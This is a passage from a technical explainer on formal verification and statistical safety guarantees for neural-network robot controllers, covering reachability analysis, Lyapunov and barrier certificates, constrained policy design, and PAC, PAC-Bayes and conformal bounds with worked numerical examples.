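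The violation rate equals the probability of an unsafe decision only if every input in the region is equally likely. But a robot's own actions determine which inputs it gets, so a policy with a violation rate of 0.1% might never come near the unsafe inputs, or it might steer toward them on every run.

For this reason, it is often more useful to know where the unsafe inputs are, so that engineers can add training in those regions or block the policy's actions there. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares an exact method with faster ones. PREMAP approximates the unsafe region with linear bounds, and RF-ProVe uses sampling and gives a probabilistic guarantee. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and in Dubin's rejoin one aircraft has to join another in formation.

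| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 85 |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 66 |

On VCAS, PREMAP is about 500 times as fast as the exact method. But if engineers block the policy only in the region PREMAP found, the policy can still make unsafe decisions in the missing 9%. A partial map helps engineers find and fix problems, but a guarantee needs a map that contains all the unsafe inputs, even if it also includes some safe ones.

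### Small networks and small regions

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. A common design for a walking policy, with 48 inputs and hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, has about 190,000. Vision-language-action models for robots often have billions.

The difficulty of a proof depends only partly on the number of parameters. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those properties concern limited changes to the pixels of particular photographs. In a small enough region around one input, most ReLUs never switch, so the network is nearly linear there and the proof needs few splits. The ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed.

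Guarantees for unseen states depend on proofs about wide regions of inputs. A proof about tiny changes to a recorded input is of little use for a robot lying on its back between two boxes. But wide regions quickly take much more computation to verify as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller regions, while halving the ranges of 48 inputs produces about 280 trillion. Verifiers don't always need to split every input, and they can split ReLUs instead, but the worst-case computation still grows either way. In the survey's tests on policies for reinforcement learning tasks, methods based on bounds scaled better than exact solvers.

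Policies with memory add another problem. A *recurrent* network carries a list of internal numbers from one step to the next, so its action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. A verifier therefore has to consider every internal state that some real history could produce. Nobody has a practical way to describe this set exactly. If the verifier uses a simple box that contains the set, it will also include states that can never occur, and may report failures that can't happen.

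Transformers use *attention*, which weighs parts of the input against each other with a softmax function. The result is curved, so a verifier can't reduce it to linear cases by deciding which units are on. Although the competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters and simplified normalization, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties, each about changing an image by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200. No other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed any image for which they found one, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

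### Proofs that survive retraining

A proof applies to one particular set of weights. Retraining the policy for a new task changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by proving a property for a range of weights before retraining begins.

Their method needs a list of every state in which some action is unsafe, meaning that it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. It starts from a policy that chooses safely in all of these states. It then looks for the largest box around the policy's weights,

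$$\theta - \alpha \;\le\; \theta' \;\le\; \theta + \alpha,$$

such that every policy in the box also chooses safely. Here $\alpha$ is a list of distances, one per weight. The method uses intervals as in the two-ReLU example, but the intervals are for the weights, and the inputs are the listed states.

To check a choice, the method adds up the probabilities that the policy gives to the safe actions. If there are $M$ of them and their total exceeds $M/(M+1)$, then at least one has a probability above $1/(M+1)$. The unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. The total has to exceed 1/2 with one safe action and 3/4 with three. The test is cautious, so a policy can fail it and still choose safely, as when it gives its only safe action 40% and two unsafe ones 30% each.

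The policy then learns the new task with PPO. After each update, the method moves any weight that has left the box back to its edge. Every version of the policy during retraining is therefore safe on the old task, without further checks.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained an agent on one arrangement of holes, retrained it on another, and then tested it on the first. EWC is a standard method that penalizes changes to weights that were important for the old task. The table gives averages over ten training runs on a four-by-four grid.

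| Retraining method | Safe choices in states with an unsafe action | Safe runs on the old task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the new task every time. The first two rows also show that the percentage of safe decisions can be misleading. An agent that chose safely in 88% of the listed states still fell in nine out of ten runs, because its usual route went through one of the states where it chose unsafely.

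The guarantee covers only the old arrangement of holes, so the agent could still fall into a new hole. It also requires a finite list of states, which a robot with continuous sensor readings doesn't have. It assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, and an agent that samples its actions can still pick an unsafe one. Finally, the box may not contain any policy good at the new task. Performance on the new task dropped slightly when the researchers enlarged the grid to eight by eight.

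### Camera images and safe paths

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write down because each input is a physical quantity. For example, "the other aircraft is directly ahead" translates into a range of angles. For a policy that takes camera images as input, a similar property might be "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake". Verifying it would require defining, in terms of pixel values, the set of all images that show a pedestrian ahead, and there is no agreed way to do this.

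Researchers use substitutes that are easier to define. One of the competition's benchmarks, MetaRoom, tests whether a network still recognizes an object after the camera moves a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimeter. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six, but real robots move their cameras much farther than the benchmark does.

Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates these images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and several tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce for the specified inputs, but not real images it can't produce, such as one with an unusual shadow or a dirty lens. Any guarantee about unseen images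 therefore depends on whether the generator can produce them.

Even a complete proof about single decisions may not guarantee that a robot is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network always commands full braking when an obstacle is less than 10 meters away, at any speed up to 30 m/s. The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 meters to stop from 20 m/s. If it begins to brake 10 meters from a stationary truck, its network satisfies the property at every step, but the car still hits the truck at about 17 m/s. By the time the property requires braking, no action can prevent the crash. Ruling this out requires a model of how the car moves and a proof that covers how the car's state changes from one decision to the next.

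## Mathematical proofs about a robot's whole path

A proof about a robot's whole path, such as the braking car's approach to the truck, has to cover the combined system

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ a model of the robot. The disturbance $w_t$, such as a gust of wind, can take any value within stated limits. The proof has to show that no sequence of disturbances can take the robot from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one.

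Suppose a drone flies down a corridor and must stay within 1 meter of the middle line. Its state $x$ is its distance from the line in meters, negative on the left. At each step the policy chooses a sideways correction $u$, and a gust moves the drone by up to 0.1 meters:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1.$$

### Computing every state the robot could reach

*Reachability analysis* starts from a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, and then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for every step computed. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier for single decisions. The program treats the policy and the robot model as one long formula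 and computes bounds on its output.

Each computed set is an over-approximation, and the next calculation starts from all of it, including states the robot can't reach. The excess can therefore grow with every step. Suppose the drone's policy outputs $u = -0.3x$ and the drone starts anywhere within 1 meter of the line. A simple interval calculation treats $x$ and $u$ separately, so it adds the largest $x$, 1, to the largest $u$, 0.3. With the gust, this gives a limit of 1.4 meters from the line after one step. But $u$ is −0.3 when $x$ is 1, so the drone can be at most 0.8 meters away. After ten steps, the calculated limit is 18 meters and the true one is about 0.35.

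A verifier that tracks how $u$ depends on $x$ avoids this error. But if the state consists of several numbers and the verifier stores each set of possible states as a box, it loses the relationships between those numbers. For example, suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees around the origin, which is roughly what happens to the angle and speed of a gently swinging pendulum in suitable units. Rotating a square of states doesn't change its size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square.

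Programs can slow this growth by storing more complicated shapes or by splitting the starting set into small pieces. Both methods take more computation. Marzari and colleagues say the need for splitting is a main obstacle to using reachability analysis on larger problems.

The result also covers only the steps in the calculation, unless a computed set lies entirely inside the starting set. In that case, the same argument applies again from there, and the robot can never leave the computed sets.

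### A region the drone cannot leave

Now suppose we don't know the formula for the drone's policy, but a verifier has shown that

$$|x + u| \le 0.8\,|x| \quad \text{for every } |x| \le 1.$$

This is a statement about single decisions. Together with the model of the drone, it implies

$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.8\,|x_t| + 0.1 \le 0.9.$$

A drone within 1 meter of the line is therefore within 0.9 meters one step later, so the same argument applies at every later step. A set like this, which the system can never leave once inside, is called an *invariant set*.

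The proof doesn't depend on which states the policy was trained on. Even if the drone never strayed more than 20 centimeters from the line during training, the guarantee holds at 90 centimeters because the verifier checked the network's output there.

The proof holds only if gusts move the drone by at most 0.2 meters. If a gust can move it by 0.3 meters, the bound becomes $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$, so the drone might leave the region the verifier checked, and the proof fails. The drone won't necessarily hit the wall. If its policy is in fact $u = -0.3x$, it still stays within $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$ meter, but the 0.8 bound alone isn't enough to prove this.

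### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The distance $|x|$ worked for the drone because each correction shrinks it. For a robot with several state variables, the distance from the target may grow for a while even when the robot is recovering well, as when a pendulum has to swing away before it can swing up. Engineers therefore look for another function of the state that shrinks at every step.

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is such a function. Write $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ for the next state without disturbances, and $x^*$ for the target state. Li and colleagues give the conditions as

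$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x),$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 and every $x$ in an invariant set. $V$ then shrinks by at least the fraction $\kappa$ at each step, so the robot approaches the target. Nobody has to follow a path, because the last condition concerns only one step from each state. For the drone without gusts, $V = |x|$ meets the conditions with $\kappa = 0.2$.

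With disturbances, $V$ may not shrink every time. Li and colleagues also cover this case. If a disturbance can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ in one step, the robot stays in the region where $V \le \rho$ as long as

$$\frac{\nu}{\kappa} \le \rho.$$

For the drone, $\rho$ is 1. Gusts of 0.1 give $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, which is small enough, but gusts of 0.3 give 1.5, which is too large.

A Lyapunov function proves more than safety, since it shows that the robot settles at a target. That is the wrong property for a walking robot, which should keep moving. A *barrier function* $h$ only shows that the robot stays out of trouble. It is negative in every unsafe state, and the region where $h(x) \ge 0$ is the one the robot must not leave. Li and colleagues state the condition for continuous time, where it limits how fast $h$ may fall. For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding condition is

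$$h(g(x)) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(x) \quad \text{whenever } h(x) \ge 0,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is zero or positive now, the right-hand side is too, so $h$ cannot be negative one step later. The robot may move toward the edge of the region but can't cross it. For the drone, $h = 1 - |x|$ meets the condition with $\alpha = 0.1$, even with gusts of 0.1. (Engineers also use barrier functions as filters that correct a policy's actions during operation.)

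### Learning the function and then verifying it

Finding a suitable Lyapunov function $V$ by hand is hard when the controller is a neural network. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train the policy and $V$ together. Their program searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, adjusts the policy and $V$ to remove the violations, and searches again. When it finds no more violations, α,β-CROWN checks every state in the region. Earlier projects used slow exact solvers during training, but this method leaves the computationally demanding proof until the end.

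The verifier can only check boxes, but the region where $V$ is below some level $\rho$ usually has a curved edge. Earlier methods required $V$ to shrink everywhere in a box, then took the largest region of this kind that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues require only that, for each state $x$ in the box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ shrinks by the required amount and the next state is still in the box. This removes the requirement that $V$ shrink at states outside the guaranteed region, where it may be impossible to meet.

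They illustrate this with a two-dimensional system that moves 10% closer to the origin at each step. With $V$ equal to the squared distance and a box from −1 to 1 in both directions, the older method guarantees only the circle that fits inside the box, while the new one guarantees the whole box, an area 27% larger. For a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, verification was possible only under the new condition, because the search kept finding violations of the older one.

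The table shows how long the final check took. When the controller receives only sensor readings, a second network estimates the state, and the proof must also cover the errors in that estimate, which doubles the number of variables.

| Simulated system | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state known | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
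| Quadcopter in a plane, full state known | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadcopter in a plane, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The pendulum's motor was also realistically weak. Its torque limit was a third of the maximum torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum, while earlier projects had allowed about 24 times as much. A motor strong enough to lift the pendulum directly makes the proof much easier.

The lidar result depends on strong assumptions. Yang and colleagues allow for an error in the controller's initial estimate of its state but assume no other uncertainty, so the proof doesn't cover wind or noisy readings. The simulated lidar calculates six distances with a formula for flat ground. A box on the floor would produce readings that the formula never gives, so the proof would not apply.

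Later work has made verification easier by taking it into account during training. *Certified training* includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so the trained controller behaves better and is easier to verify. Li and colleagues report that a quadcopter controller trained this way could be verified five times as fast as one trained only on counterexamples.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, instead design the network for $V$ to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights. The verifier then only has to check that $V$ shrinks. Training the two networks from random weights often fails, so they first train the policy to copy a linear quadratic regulator. Once the proof succeeds in one region, the program tries to extend it outward in rings without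 retraining. They tested the method on a pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a path.

These proofs leave out a small area around the target, where $V$ is almost zero and shrinks so little that even a slightly loose bound makes the proof fail. Under further conditions, the proof shows that the robot gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it reaches the exact point. This is enough for most safety properties, because a drone that hovers a centimeter from its target is rarely in danger.

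### Building the property into the policy

The methods so far check a policy without restricting its form near the forbidden region. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) restricts that form in advance by forcing the network to be *affine* in a buffer next to the region, so that it computes the same weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant throughout the buffer. A ReLU network is already affine in pieces, and the method makes the whole buffer lie within one piece.

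In their simplest example, a point moves around a square with sides of length 1, by up to 0.1 per step in each direction. It must not move up across a horizontal line at height 0.7. The buffer is a strip 0.1 high just under the line, so the point can't jump over it in one step. If the policy doesn't move the point upward at any of the strip's four corners, it doesn't do so anywhere in the strip, because an affine function on a box takes its highest value at a corner.

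The proof doesn't cover crossings from above. Bouvier and colleagues argue that the trained policy won't attempt one because its target is above the line, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

Real robots don't move in such a simple way, so the method needs a margin. Let $Cs \le d$ be the constraint, where $C$ is a list of weights, $s$ the state and $d$ the limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, anywhere in the buffer, between the robot's true rate of change of $Cs$ and the rate given by an affine model. For time steps of length $\delta t$, the condition at each corner is

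$$C(s_{j+1} - s_j) \le -2\varepsilon\,\delta t.$$

At each corner, the true rate is at most $-2\varepsilon$, so the rate in the affine model is at most $-\varepsilon$. The affine model combined with an affine policy is also affine, so this bound of $-\varepsilon$ holds throughout the buffer. The true rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the model's, so it is never positive. The robot therefore never gets closer to the limit while it is in the buffer.

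The method requires knowing only $\varepsilon$, not the affine model itself, and the policy can learn with any standard algorithm. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints that had to reach a target under a forbidden block. The ten-dimensional state consists of the joint angles and the three coordinates of the arm's tip. They ran each trained policy 500 times.

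| Method | Reached the target without a violation | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| TD3 | 12.0% | 28.4% |

TD3, a standard algorithm, was trained with a reward that penalized violations, and CPO limits the expected total of violations. PPO-Barrier learns a barrier function but doesn't prove that the function meets the condition. The method still violated the constraint in about one run in seven, which shows why verification matters.

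The guarantee for the arm depends on $\varepsilon$, which the researchers estimated from randomly sampled movements. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. The number of corners also doubles with each added dimension, so a ten-dimensional box has 1,024.

The guarantee also applies only to quantities that the action affects directly. The simulated arm's policy commands changes in joint angles, which move the arm at once. In a second experiment, the policy pushed a cart to balance a pole. A push changes the pole's rotation speed first and its angle only later, so the researchers could guarantee a limit on the speed but not that the pole would stay up. In tests, the pole still stayed up from more starting positions than with ordinary PPO. The braking car has the same problem, because brakes directly change its speed, not its distance from the truck.

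### Replacing the network with a decision tree

An older approach is to verify a *decision tree* instead of a neural network. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network by reinforcement learning and then trained a decision tree to copy it. Their algorithm, VIPER, collects examples as DAgger does but concentrates on states where a wrong action would reduce future reward the most.

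They tried it on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which the player has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but a logic solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers fixed this by adding one rule to the tree. (Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.) The solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof shows that a ball from the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument applies again each time it returns.

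The proof applies only to the tree, so the robot has to run the tree instead of the network. The original network did not have this weakness, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had others.

They also copied a policy that moves a cart to the right while balancing a pole. The solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for ten steps and only for a linear approximation of the cart's motion. When the task was just to balance the pole, both the network and the tree got perfect scores, yet neither was stable. The reward required only that the pole not fall too low, and a policy can achieve this without bringing the pole to rest.

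Trees become large on harder tasks. A tree that copied a policy for HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, needed 9,757 nodes to get a similar score, and Bastani and colleagues did not report a safety proof for it. There is also less reason to replace networks with trees now that verifiers can check some networks directly.

### How large the verified systems are

Yang and colleagues' lidar quadcopter has eight variables, while earlier verified neural controllers of this type had handled two to four. Bouvier and colleagues' arm has ten, but its guarantee depends on an estimate from samples. Both teams tested their controllers only in simulation.

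A four-legged robot like the Go1 needs at least 36 numbers to describe its motion: 12 for the position, orientation and velocities of its trunk, and an angle and a speed for each of its 12 joints. If a verifier has to halve the range of every variable once, it gets 256 boxes with eight variables and about 69 billion with 36. The forces on the robot also change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, so its model is harder to bound than that of a drone in free flight.

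Recent papers still treat verification as the bottleneck. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions, and *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact methods are still hard to scale. As Marzari and colleagues put it, certificates such as Lyapunov functions shift the burden rather than remove it, because someone then has to verify the certificate.

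The programs that carry out these proofs can also have gaps. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier project's program for a six-dimensional aircraft model skipped parts of the region it was supposed to check. The corrected version failed to complete the proof.

### Whether better world models would solve the problem

Proponents of *guaranteed safe AI*, including Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), expect better world models to make proofs like these possible for more complex systems. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, like $f$ above but potentially much broader. Critics reply that the model is the weak point, since even a correct proof can rely on a model that doesn't match the real world.

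Roboticists also disagree about how easy it is to get a good model. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that one is available, because equations of motion exist for most real robots, including the humanoid Atlas. But Bouvier and colleagues write that a precise model is typically unavailable in reinforcement learning.

The experiments on physical robots support the critics. The humanoid TOCABI fell on a gym mat when controlled by policies trained in a simulator with rigid ground. A proof based on the same simulator would also have assumed rigid ground, so the robot could still have fallen on the mat.

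But a model doesn't have to be exact. The proof for the drone allows any sideways push of up to 0.2 meters per step, whether it comes from wind, a weak motor or an error in the equations. Unlike domain randomization, it doesn't require a list of the possible kinds of error. If the likely error is larger, engineers can look for a policy that corrects more strongly. With a policy that satisfies $|x + u| \le 0.7\,|x|$, the drone could tolerate pushes of up to 0.3 meters. If the assumed errors are too large for any policy to correct, no such proof is possible.

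Someone also has to justify the limit on the error in states where nobody has measured it, and an estimate from samples may miss the worst case. α,β-CROWN can use a neural network as the model of the robot, but a learned model can extrapolate as badly as a learned policy. The proof would then hold for the learned model but might not hold for the real robot.

A modest error limit is believable for a pendulum or a drone in still air, because the physics is simple. A limit is much harder to defend for a robot that walks over rubble or among people. Better models would help in both cases, but a proof about the model can't show that the gusts in a real corridor stay below 0.2 meters per step, and evidence for that can only come from measurements in the corridor.

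## Guarantees estimated from test runs

Engineers can also support a guarantee by running the policy many times and counting the failures. This requires neither equations of motion nor access to the network's weights. It gives a limit on the failure rate, not a proof that failure is impossible, and that limit applies only to conditions like those in the test.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails in any given run with an unknown probability $p$, and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs cleanly. If a policy does get through, a failure rate of 1% or more would mean a stroke of luck that comes up less than one time in twenty, so engineers can reject that rate at 95% confidence. To find the limit for any number of runs, set the probability of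 a clean record to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Typical robot tests are near the top of this table. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, one leading team makes 50 hardware runs and 200 simulated ones for each task, policy and condition. Even if all 200 succeed, the failure rate could still be 1.5%. Three million runs of 20 seconds each would take one robot almost two years. At the speed of the ANYmal training described earlier, a simulator could finish them in about seven hours, but the limit on the failure rate would then apply only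 to the simulated robot.

A test can still put an upper limit on the probability of failure when a few runs fail. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for $k$ failures in $N$ runs, in which the probability of a safe run follows a beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. With no failures, the formula gives the same limit as above. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%.

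### Independent runs and a fixed policy

Robot tests often contain fewer independent runs than they seem to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can correlate the results. Suppose a robot makes 300 runs on 20 floors, and whether it falls depends entirely on the floor. The test then has only 20 independent results, so if the robot never falls, the upper limit on its fall rate is 13.9% instead of 1%.

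Cutting one long run into many short ones has the same problem, because each piece begins where the last one ended. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a paper on a power grid controller, therefore treats each complete simulated run as one sample.

The policy also has to stay the same, and engineers have to choose it before they see the results. If a company tests 20 policies for 300 runs each, and every one of them fails 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass every run. Presenting that policy as "tested 300 times without a failure" would be misleading. If engineers retrain a policy after it fails in run 250, the count starts again from zero.

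### When the environment changes

The limit assumes that test runs and deployed runs come from the same distribution. The *total variation distance* $\varepsilon$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Failure is one such event, so

$$p_{\text{deployed}} \le p_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon.$$

With 300 clean runs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit rises from 1% to 11%. More testing under the old conditions hardly helps, since even a billion clean runs leave a limit of 10%.

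The true risk may rise by the full $\varepsilon$, rise by much less, or even fall. Suppose 10% of deployed runs are on soft ground, which the test never included, and the rest are like the test runs. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and if the robot always falls on soft ground and never elsewhere, its failure rate rises by the full 10 percentage points.

Engineers rarely know $\varepsilon$, because calculating it requires the probabilities of all the situations the robot will meet after deployment. They can estimate a lower bound by training a classifier to tell test runs from deployed ones. If the two are equally common and the classifier is right 55% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1, but a better classifier might show that it is larger. To show that some condition missing from the test affects fewer than one deployed run in a million, engineers would have to observe about three million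 deployed runs, and they could count the failures in those runs directly.

### Bounds from sampled scenarios

A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee has a confidence level ("probably") and a failure rate that it still permits ("approximately"). The simplest example is the limit on the failure rate after test runs without failures.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use PAC bounds to choose training scenarios for a policy. They trained PPO from images on two simulated tasks, the four-legged Ant and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. A second network compressed each image into a short list of numbers. They then used 1,000 recorded runs to fit two boundaries in this compressed space, one around a cautious estimate of the safe region and one around a generous estimate. States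 between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe", and the second phase of training used starting positions likely to lead to them.

The table shows the resulting lower and upper limits on the probability of a violation, at 99.9% confidence.

| | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| After more ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| After practice in tentatively unsafe states | 9–18% | 10–15% |

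The targeted practice clearly narrowed the intervals, but a policy with a narrow interval can still be unsafe. Taken at face value, the last row means both policies still violate their constraints in at least 9% of runs.

The calculation rests on a theorem about fitted boundaries. If $N$ runs include $k$ violations and the boundary has $d$ adjustable numbers, a failure limit $\epsilon$ holds with confidence $1-\delta$ when

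$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

For $k=0$ and $d=1$, this is the formula for clean runs. More adjustable numbers raise the limit, because a flexible boundary can fit the recorded runs well by chance.

Prashant and Easwaran's published upper limits may be too low because they were calculated with a shorter formula than the theorem's. For 1,000 clean runs and $d=2$, the shorter formula gives 0.47%, while the theorem gives 0.92%. Even with no fitted boundary, 1,000 clean runs support an upper limit no lower than 0.69% at this confidence.

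Prashant and Easwaran also assume that every starting state is safe and that the recorded runs are representative of deployment. They call the second assumption trivial, but it requires $\varepsilon$ to be zero. They recalculate the limits after the second phase, which is necessary because the policy has changed by then.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

Engineers often want to use the same environments for training and for the guarantee, particularly when real environments are scarce. Simply counting successes can't give a valid guarantee in this case, since a policy may do well in its training environments only because it has adapted to them. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) corrects for this with a penalty that grows with how much the policy has adapted.

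The method works with a probability distribution over policies. Engineers choose a distribution $P_0$, the *prior*, before they see any data. Training then produces a new distribution $P$, and the robot draws its policy from $P$. Let $C_S(P)$ be the average failure rate in $N$ training environments and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ the expected rate in new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C_{\mathcal D}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

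The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far training has moved $P$ from $P_0$. Even when it is zero, the penalty for $\delta=0.01$ is about 20 percentage points with 100 environments and 2 points with 10,000. (Majumdar and colleagues report figures from a somewhat tighter version of the inequality.)

The main example is a simulated wheeled robot that drives for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. It chooses among 50 simple steering rules, each of which turns the robot away from nearby obstacles. With 100 training environments, the method guarantees an average success rate of at least 82.2%. In 100,000 further environments, the robot succeeded about 91.3% of the time. A separate test with nine failures in 100 environments would support about the same guarantee, but those environments would be needed in addition to the 100 used for training.

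| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Wheeled robot | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Robot arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Small drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

The grasping policy is a neural network that works from depth images. It grasped 82% of new objects when trained with the penalty and about 78% when trained without it, so in this case the penalty also improved performance.

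The drone trained in simulation and flew in a real netted area, while the guarantee applies to new environments from the simulated distribution. The drone's 18 successes are consistent with the guarantee but can't confirm it, since on their own they support a success rate of only about 72%. The drone also had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system calculated what one would have measured.

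All these guarantees apply to averages over environments and over the policies in $P$. A single policy drawn from $P$ could be much worse than the average. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed policy may be preferable when safety is critical.

They also derive a version of the guarantee for test environments whose distribution differs from the training distribution by a limited KL divergence. In their experiment, the average obstacle radius was 11 centimeters larger in the test environments. With 5,000 environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with 93.0% when the distribution stayed the same. They knew the size of the change because they had defined both distributions, but in a warehouse or a home, someone would have to guess it.

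Applying PAC-Bayes to the individual steps of a run is harder. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the basic inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) allows for dependent steps by including the *mixing time* in the bound. This is roughly the number of steps until the robot's state no longer depends on where it started, and the paper estimates it from how quickly the rewards stop being correlated. If the true mixing time is 100 times the estimate, the safety margin in the bound should be ten times as wide as the one calculated.

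In tests on four simulated robots, the bounds became tighter as training went on. But they are bounds on the expected discounted reward, which can be high even if the robot sometimes falls.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a margin for the next run. Suppose a drone makes 99 test flights, and engineers record the farthest it strayed from its planned path on each. They use the 95th smallest of these distances as the margin. The next flight is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 flights by this distance, so it has a 95% chance of staying within the margin. If every planned path is farther than this margin from any wall, the next flight has at most a 5% chance of hitting one.

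In general, for $n$ test runs and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. It doesn't matter how the drone works or what distribution its errors have. But $k$ can't be larger than $n$, so a permitted failure rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 test runs.

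That is fewer than the three million clean runs above, because the guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over all the sets of test flights the engineers might have collected. For one in twenty of those sets, the true probability of staying within the margin is below 91%.

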